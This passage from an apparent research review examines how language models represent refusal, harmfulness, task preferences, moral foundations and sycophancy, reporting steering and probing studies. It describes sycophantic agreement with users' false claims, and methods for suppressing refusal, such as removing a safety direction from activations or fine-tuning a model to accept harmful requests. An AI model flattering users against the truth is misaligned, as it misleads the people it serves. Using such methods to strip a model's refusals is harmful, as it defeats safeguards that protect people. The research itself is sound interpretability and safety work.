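To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues also asked the model, after each request, whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". If the refusal direction had made the model judge the request harmful, the answer should have changed to "Certainly", so this direction seems to make refusal-like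 words more likely without changing the judgement of harm.

However, they added the two directions at different tokens. Adding the refusal direction to the request alone had little effect, so they added it to the whole prompt. When they compared directions from different positions under equal conditions, the direction from the end of the request still changed the judgement of harm most. They also fine-tuned a model until it accepted many harmful requests, and its harmfulness representation hardly changed. These results are good evidence that the two directions have different causal roles.

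The findings on disguised requests are less consistent. Yeo and colleagues compared reworded harmful requests that the models accepted with plainly worded versions that they refused. In Llama, the common latents were 40% less active on the accepted versions and the harm latents only 10% less active, so the model apparently still represented the harm. In Gemma, the common latents were 73% less active and the harm latents 49% less active, which is a much weaker separation.

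Zhao and colleagues also carried out part of the cross-context test. They computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions in Qwen2 7B for each category of harm. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the refusal direction averaged 0.89. They then subtracted a harmfulness direction from the model's activations on requests about hate, harassment and violence, and measured how often it answered "No" when asked whether the request could cause harm.

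| Source of the harmfulness direction | Share of "No" answers on hate, harassment and violence |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |

These figures fit neither one shared judgement of harm nor a separate one for each category. The direction from adult content worked perfectly on a different category, while the one from political campaigning worked on only a third of the requests. If harmfulness were a single direction, averaging over categories should have estimated it better, but the average did much worse than the category's own direction. This could be partly because the average is shorter. Averaging eleven equally long directions with pairwise cosines of 0.6 gives a vector about 20% shorter than each of them, so adding or subtracting it without rescaling has a weaker effect.

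This covers only one test category in one model, with the best layer chosen for each direction. Still, both studies find that the categories differ mostly in how models represent harm, and that what they share is mostly in refusal.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied eleven types of refusal. Some concern hate speech, crime or unqualified professional advice. Others concern incomplete questions, tasks the model cannot do, or questions that treat it as a person. For each type, they subtracted a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on requests of that type.

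In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92. The hate speech direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.42 with each of the directions for incomplete questions and for questions that treat the model as a person. Estimates of the same direction from different prompts had cosine similarities of at least 0.97, so these differences are not noise. Zhao and colleagues found very similar refusal directions, but they compared only kinds of harm, which explains much of the apparent disagreement with these results.

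A cosine of about 0.4 or 0.5 is weak evidence for a shared refusal component, because ten of the eleven directions use the same pool of harmless requests. Suppose the average activations for hate speech, incomplete questions and harmless requests were all perpendicular and equally long. Subtracting the harmless average from the other two would give directions with a cosine of 0.5, even though the averages for hate speech and incomplete questions shared no component.

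Joad and colleagues tested these directions by adding each one to Gemma's activations. At a high strength, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and 93% of harmless ones. At a lower strength, the model refused 47% of harmless requests with the direction for incomplete questions and 100% with the one for crime. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one control for refusal, though they acknowledge that the effects become nearly identical only at high strength. When the model refuses almost everything, the directions have little room to differ.

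The reasons Gemma gave for refusing also differed between directions. With the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, every refusal mentioned the limits of an AI system. With the direction for incomplete questions, 76% of refusals said the request was unclear. With most of the directions for harmful content, nearly all refusals cited safety or ethics. In Llama 3 8B, the reasons were less distinct. The directions have roughly the same effect on whether Gemma refuses but different effects on the reasons it gives, so whether they have one effect depends on which outcome researchers measure.

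The steered model's reasons for refusing could simply reflect the topics of the prompts. To check this, the researchers rewrote the prompts to invite another type of refusal on the same topic, and recomputed the directions. This clearly changed the model's reasons in one of six cases, where refusals citing its capabilities rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. In three cases, the intended reason appeared in only 4 to 7 more answers, and in the other two it did not become more common.

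Removing directions showed more clearly how far different kinds of refusal overlap. Joad and colleagues took requests of eleven types that Gemma had refused, then removed a direction derived from safety prompts while Gemma responded to them again. It refused at most 15% of the requests in each of the seven types related to safety and content, but still refused 34% to 45% in the other four. The safety direction thus has a similar effect across kinds of harm, but refusals for other reasons depend partly on something else.

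Joad and colleagues also removed the direction for each type and tested the effect on a pool of all eleven types. In Gemma, removing any one direction changed at most about 14% of refusals, which they describe as poor transfer between types. But the directions may not have worked within their own types either. Removing the one for hate speech changed only 0.6% of refusals in the group of content types that includes hate speech. Because the effect was so small even there, we can't use this direction to determine whether refusal of hate speech shares a mechanism with other refusals.

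A direction computed from a mixture of all the types did better, changing on average 46% of refusals in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen. The study's main table gives much higher figures for this mixture, but those figures match the ones its appendix gives for other directions. In Qwen and Llama, some directions from single types also worked on many of the requests, so the poor results in Gemma may not be typical.

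### Shared latents behind different directions

Joad and colleagues then looked for the shared component in dictionaries of 16,384 latents for Gemma. For each type of refusal, they ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 latents were the same for all eleven types. Joad and colleagues see these shared latents as a reusable core, with a smaller number of other latents for particular styles and subjects.

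The same latents can produce different directions. If one type of refusal activates two perpendicular latents with strengths 3 and 1, and another activates them with strengths 1 and 3, the resulting vectors have a cosine of only 0.6. Comparing the directions would suggest two related representations, while counting latents would suggest that both types use the same latents.

However, a list of 1,000 latents may be too long to reveal a shared core. A latent that is inactive on every request has a difference of zero. If fewer than 1,000 latents have a difference above zero, these inactive latents fill the rest of the list, and they could be the same ones for every type. The much shorter lists used for steering are more reliable evidence, and some latents were in the top ten for several types. Steering with the average direction of a type's top ten also increased refusals in most cases.

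### Why one latent is not enough

All three studies intervened on groups of latents or on whole directions. An intervention on a single latent is harder to interpret, partly because a latent from a split value accounts for only some of that value's effect. If a dictionary has separate honesty latents for medicine, law and code, turning off the medical one changes only medical answers. If the three fields are equally common, the average effect of turning it off is at most a third of the effect of removing the whole honesty direction. Someone who ranked latents by average effect could miss honesty altogether because each of its latents scores too low.

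Turning off latents one at a time can also hide the effect of latents that are active together. Suppose a model refuses whenever the total activation along the refusal direction is above 0.5, and five latents each supply 0.2. Turning off any one leaves 0.8, so the model still refuses and each latent appears to have no effect. Turning off three leaves 0.4, and the model stops refusing. Joad and colleagues cite a related finding by Prakash and colleagues that some refusal latents stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. In such a model, even a latent that normally causes refusals might seem unnecessary.

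Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, predict a latent's effect from weights alone. They compare its decoder direction with the model's output weights to see which next words it makes more likely. If the top words form a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold", they count the latent as semantic. They then check the prediction by setting the latent to zero on the text that activates it most.

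The predictions held up well in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a semantic latent changed the score of its predicted word more than removing a non-semantic latent of matched size. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and at most 0.13 for the others. But these are effects on one word in the latent's most favourable context. Setting a latent to zero subtracts only that latent's vector, so the experiment did not test related latents that carry the same value elsewhere.

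A latent's label can also be misleading, because it usually describes the text that activates the latent and not what the latent does to the output. Liu and Deng found that only about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma models were semantic by their definition. The exact share means little because they chose the cutoffs, but they also found a clear change across layers in Llama. In its early layers, many latents had detectors that matched particular input words, but almost none had decoder directions that favoured a coherent group of output words. In the final layer, more than half had such directions. A label based on activating text may therefore describe an early latent's input correctly without indicating its effect.

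One of the refusal latents that Yeo and colleagues found in Llama has an automatic label about advertising and promotional content. Joad and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label individual latents more than once, using different sets of examples. GPT-4 described one latent as being about malware and the exposure of private information when the examples came from requests about crime, and about translating attached media when they came from tasks the model couldn't do. Both labels describe requests that the model should decline, so the latent's function may be more general than either label.

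Researchers can check latents' labels with a steering grid, which has latents as rows and measured behaviours as columns. For example, they could steer with latents labelled "honesty", "caution" and "politeness" and score the answers for all three qualities. If the "honesty" latent mainly makes answers more cautious, its label describes where it is active but not what it causes. Combining the grid with the cross-context test would show whether a medical honesty latent and a legal one both make answers more honest, or whether one only adds disclaimers.

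### What the refusal studies add on split latents

Shi and colleagues noted that no study had established distinct causal roles for the split latents of GPT-2's position attribute. The refusal studies partly fill this gap by showing that interventions can distinguish between latents involved in the same behaviour. Yeo and colleagues did this by finding that the specific latents helped to activate the common ones. Zhao and colleagues distinguished between two directions by adding a task on which they had different effects.

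But neither study followed a single latent as it split. The latents specific to fraud and violence may never have been a single latent in a narrower dictionary. They also differ in meaning, unlike the position latents, so their different roles are less surprising. For a closer comparison, researchers would need to trace a general refusal latent across dictionary widths, as for a persona, and let the common latents change when they turn off each child.

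## Single directions fitted from labels for preference, morality and sycophancy

In most research on values in language models, researchers fit one direction to labeled examples instead of using a dictionary, then test it by reading or steering. They often report a single direction that works across many topics or personas, whereas a wide dictionary tends to have many latents for anything broad. These results are compatible because a probe returns one direction per label, however the model represents the property. For example, a researcher studying the same model would get one honesty direction by labeling all answers as honest or dishonest, but three by labeling honesty separately in medicine, law and code.

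### How good an average can look

Suppose a model has k separate directions for a value, one for each context. Each has length one, and every pair has cosine ρ. A direction fitted on all the contexts together will be close to their average. The sum of the k directions has a dot product of 1 + (k−1)ρ with each of them and a squared length of k(1 + (k−1)ρ), so the cosine between the average and any one direction is

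$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

| Number of directions | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.22 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The average of five orthogonal directions can make a good classifier. Suppose honest and dishonest answers in each of five contexts lie six standard deviations apart along that context's own direction, with equal noise in every direction. A probe along that direction classifies 99.9% of the context's answers correctly. Along the average of the five directions, the gap is only 45% as large, but a probe still classifies 91% of answers correctly in every context. If each pair of directions instead has a cosine of 0.22, accuracy rises to 97%. Steering along the average moves the activation 45% as far along each direction as steering with that direction itself would, or 61% as far when the cosines are 0.22.

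A direction fitted on every context is therefore weak evidence that a value is one direction, even if it works fairly well everywhere. The stricter test from the first section, fitting on medicine and testing on law, is much more informative. In the same example, the medicine probe would get about 75% right on law if the directions for the two contexts had a cosine of 0.22, and only 50% if they were unrelated.

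### One preference vector under seven personas

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind with personas as the contexts. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests, and had a model repeatedly choose which of two tasks to complete. They computed each task's utility from these choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. They then fitted a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activation at the end of the prompt, and called the probe's weights the preference vector.

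On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as mathematics or fiction, out of the fitting and tested on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87, so the vector captures more than which topics the model likes and dislikes.

The probe's readings also changed when the model's preferences changed. With Gemma in its default helpful-assistant persona, the probe scored harmful answers 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. Under a prompt that described a cruel character called Damien Kross, it scored them 1.15 points higher. A probe fitted to predict the same utilities from a separate model's text embeddings did not reverse, so the wording of the conversation does not easily explain the change. The scores reversed only in Gemma's activations at the end of an answer. In Qwen,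 and at the end of the user's request in both models, the gap only shrank towards zero.

In their main comparison, Gilg and colleagues used Gemma with seven personas: the default Assistant and six created by prompts (the evil character, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and an AI that believes it has experiences). They applied the probe fitted on the Assistant to the other six personas' activations. If the probe detected only what the Assistant would like, it should predict another persona's preferences no better than the Assistant's own utilities do. The Assistant's utilities correlated with the evil character's preferences at −0.146, while the probe's predictions correlated with them at +0.243. The probe beat this baseline for all six personas, as did every probe fitted on one of the seven personas and tested on another.

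But a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variance, and the probes were biased towards the persona used to fit them. For pairs that did not include the Assistant, predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the preferences of the training persona and only 0.43 with those of the persona being tested. The probes seem to combine something that changes with the active persona and something specific to the training persona's tastes.

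The weights of the seven probes also look almost unrelated, with a mean cosine of 0.09. Gilg and colleagues argue that this does not imply different features, because probes with different weights can make similar predictions. Suppose activations vary ten times as much along one direction as along any other, and two probes each put a weight of 0.3 on that direction and 0.95 on a direction the other probe doesn't use. Their cosine is 0.09, but their predictions have a correlation of 0.91. This is a fair objection to counting directions by the cosines of probe weights, but transfer between personas in the experiment averaged only about 0.44, so the sharing was partial.

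The steering results are stronger evidence of unity. At layer 23 of Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added the Assistant's preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. As they raised the strength from its most negative to its most positive value, the share of trials in which the model chose the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. Random directions had no effect. Under the six other personas, the share rose on average from about 5% to 95%. The vector came from the Assistant alone, so averaging over personas cannot explain its effect on the others. The vector might still make a task more prominent rather than more attractive, and they do not claim to have ruled this out.

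The vector had nearly the same effect across these personas when they chose between two tasks, but its effects differed in open conversation. Steering made the evil persona more evil, raising its rating from 3.14 to 4.9 on questions about itself, while the Assistant's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. These results are consistent only if we describe the effect as strengthening whatever the current persona favours.

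Removing this vector from Gemma's activations left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged. The researchers suggest that other directions also carry the preference, or that one direction out of 5,376 is too small a part of the activation to matter. The second explanation fits poorly with their control, in which removing a random direction changed up to a quarter of choices. They also fitted a new vector to what was left after the removal. It predicted the utilities of familiar topics and of other personas about as well as the original, but not those of unfamiliar topics. Gilg and colleagues therefore claim only that a direction with these properties exists, not that it is the only one.

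In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering the larger Qwen model at the usual strengths shifted its choices by only 6 percentage points at most. Probes also did not transfer between the Assistant and a sadist persona that the researchers fine-tuned into the model. The Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's. Fine-tuning does not always prevent transfer, since a probe from Llama 3.1 8B beat the baseline on characters that other researchers had trained into that model's weights. Gilg and colleagues consider it possible that smaller models fit different personas into a shared space and larger ones keep them more separate.

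No dictionary was fitted to the preference vector, so it could match a single latent or be a sum of many, such as latents for liking mathematics and disliking cruelty. Neither reading nor steering along the whole vector can distinguish these two cases.

### Six moral foundations and what they share

Preference is a single label that covers every task, whereas moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted a separate probe for each of these six foundations on small OLMo models. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about one foundation from neutral sentences matched in length, grammar and topic.

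In the smallest model, the mean cosine between the six directions was 0.22 at the first layer, where the estimates were unstable, and 0.23 to 0.27 at the layers where they were stable. The directions are therefore distinct but have something in common. To check whether any six concepts would give the same result, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the procedure with non-moral ones, such as verb tense, sentiment and formality:

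| Concepts | Neutral sentences | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six moral foundations | Matched separately to each sentence | 0.26 |
| Six non-moral concepts | Matched separately to each sentence | 0.01 |
| Six non-moral concepts | The same 40 for every concept | 0.53 |

The first two rows are good evidence that moral sentences share a component that the non-moral ones lack. It could be emotional intensity, since moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves this open. The last row is a warning for other studies. Using one set of neutral examples for every concept made unrelated concepts look more alike than the moral foundations do. (Most of the refusal directions in the previous section came from a shared pool of harmless requests.)

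The six directions have a mean pairwise cosine of 0.26, so their average has a cosine of 0.62 with each, compared with 0.41 if they were unrelated. A single probe for "moral content" could work well on all six foundations even though its direction matches none of theirs. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* also reports that the leading axis of the six directions captures 38% of their variance. When the pairwise cosines are about equal, this share is the square of the 0.62, so it is not further evidence that the directions are related.

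The six probes were nearly perfect on new sentences, but this doesn't show that the model's activations are organized by these six moral foundations. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped a 7-billion-parameter model's activations on moral sentences without using the labels, the groups barely matched the foundations. Their agreement was at most 0.032, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Probes fitted to a rival theory's categories might also work.

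The directions also depend on the examples used to fit them. Reblitz-Richardson fitted a second set from published vignettes that psychologists wrote to illustrate the same foundations. For each foundation, the cosine between the two directions was only 0.07 to 0.21. By comparison, directions for *different* foundations, fitted to the original data by the same method, had a mean cosine of 0.41, though at another layer. With only five vignettes per foundation, noise must account for some of the disagreement. Still, the cosine between the two "care" directions alone gives little reason to think they represent the same value.

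### Care in fourteen models and their dictionaries

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied five of these foundations in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, they took the average activation on about 200 scenarios and subtracted the average on scenarios about either the other foundations or breaches of ordinary social convention. They conclude that the foundations lie along separate axes, and see this as evidence for theories in which morality has several irreducible parts and against theories that reduce it to harm.

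Part of that separation depends on the comparison, because subtracting the average of the other foundations removes whatever all five have in common. If the five original directions have equal cosines, the new ones have a cosine of −0.25 with one another, whether the original cosine was 0 or 0.9. Directions made this way will always look separate, so they can't be used to tell whether a model has an underlying general representation of harm. The comparison with social conventions keeps a shared moral component. When Yu and colleagues applied their directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, all five distinguished moral posts from ordinary ones in every model before chat training, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations.

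For the models with publicly available SAEs, Yu and colleagues also ranked latents by the cosine between their decoder direction and a foundation's direction from the comparison with social conventions. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the highest-ranked latents for care fell into distinct groups, including one for physical suffering and one for emotional distress. The SAE therefore divided care into parts that nobody had labelled, although the label "care" had given a single direction.

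Steering with the sum of the decoder directions of a foundation's top ten latents, rescaled to length one, changed answers to a moral questionnaire more than steering with the foundation's own direction in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation. This doesn't show that the ten latents have separate effects, because their sum, like the foundation's own direction, is an average. If each latent has a cosine of 0.2 with the care direction and the ten have nothing else in common, their sum has a cosine of 0.54 with that direction. A better test of whether care is one value would be to steer with the latents for physical suffering and check whether the model also takes emotional distress more seriously.

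### Agreement, praise and truth

Earlier studies had steered models with a single sycophancy direction. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) instead used separate labels for sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and sycophantic praise (exaggerated compliments). Their prompts covered simple arithmetic and facts, and they kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. They computed a direction for each behaviour by subtracting the average activation on responses without it from the average on responses with it.

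In Qwen3-30B, the two directions for agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. It fell to 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered after layer 35. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer. The number of distinct directions therefore depends on the layer, as it does with truth directions for negated statements.

Steering along each direction mostly changed the intended behaviour. The table gives the size of that change divided by the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours, averaged over layers.

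| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 23.1 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.3 | 6.7 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 8.0 | 36.8 |

The effects were much smaller on a separate set of questions about common misconceptions. Steering Qwen3-30B along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 2.9 to 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by at most 0.2.

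The case for separating praise from agreement is strong. Genuine and sycophantic agreement are harder to interpret because they differ in whether the answer is true. Suppose the model has one direction a for agreement and a perpendicular direction t for truth. Genuine agreement is then a + t, and sycophantic agreement is a − t. If the length of t grew over the layers from 0.07 to 0.5 to 0.93 times the length of a, the cosine between the two kinds of agreement would fall from 0.99 to 0.6 to 0.07, as it did in Qwen.

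This account could also explain the selective steering. Adding a − t makes the model more inclined to agree and more inclined to give a false answer. Both changes favour sycophantic agreement when the user is wrong, but they work against each other when the user is right, so genuine agreement might hardly change. The results therefore don't establish whether the model has two kinds of agreement or a single kind combined with truth. A wide dictionary raises the same problem when it has a latent for each combination of value and context.

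Some evidence counts against the simpler account. If sycophantic lies differed from honest agreement along an ordinary truth direction, truth probes should have detected them, but nearly all of Ying and colleagues' probes failed to. However, Ying and colleagues used a different model and different prompts, and Vennemeyer and colleagues say that how sycophancy relates to honesty and deception is still an open question. They could test the simpler account by steering along the sum of their two agreement directions. If the account is right, the model should agree more with both true and false claims.

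*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* divides sycophancy differently, into agreement with a user about verifiable facts and agreement about matters of opinion. It fitted probes and steering vectors on one kind and tested them on the other. Some models had more unified representations of the two, while others had more distinct ones that interfered with each other. Models may therefore differ in how many kinds of sycophancy they represent, even when the labels stay the same.

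### Labels set the grain of a probe

Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why a single sycophancy direction worked in earlier research. A difference of averages computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction of every behaviour in the mixture. If the examples contain equal parts agreement and praise, and the directions for the two are perpendicular, the resulting direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each. Steering along it increases both together. Hedging in a narrow dictionary also produces a direction that overlaps with more than one feature.

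Finer labels divide a value much as a wider dictionary does, and they have no natural stopping point either. A researcher could label honesty about law, about contract law and about shipping contracts, and would get a different direction for each. High accuracy would not show that any of these was a separate kind of honesty, because a probe can do well on "honest about shipping contracts" by combining a general honesty direction with a direction for the topic. With few examples, a probe can also fit arbitrary labels. Reblitz-Richardson had 64 training sentences for each foundation and activations with 2,048 entries. With that many entries, a probe can normally separate the training sentences perfectly however they are labelled, so only the accuracy on new sentences is informative.

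A preference direction also depends partly on which tasks researchers use to fit it, just as a dictionary's latents depend on its training text. Gilg and colleagues recomputed their preference vector five times, each time leaving out one source of tasks. The vector fitted without the harmful requests had a cosine of 0.96 with the original. The cosine was only 0.71 when they left out a collection of everyday instructions, although the utilities of the remaining tasks hardly changed.

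Labels have an advantage over width because researchers can choose them before looking at the model and hold out some contexts for testing. This makes the transfer from the Assistant to the evil persona convincing, despite the low correlation. But a probe cannot reveal a division that nobody labeled, such as the one between physical suffering and emotional distress.

Researchers could combine the methods by comparing the preference vector with dictionaries of several widths trained on Gemma. Suppose a wide dictionary has fifty latents that each have a cosine of 0.2 with the vector and share nothing else. None of them would look like a latent for preference, but their sum would have a cosine of 0.82 with it. Researchers could then apply the test suggested earlier for the ten persona latents, removing each latent's component along the preference vector before steering with the remainder. If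 some latents still changed which tasks the model chose, the single vector would have combined several preferences with their own causes.
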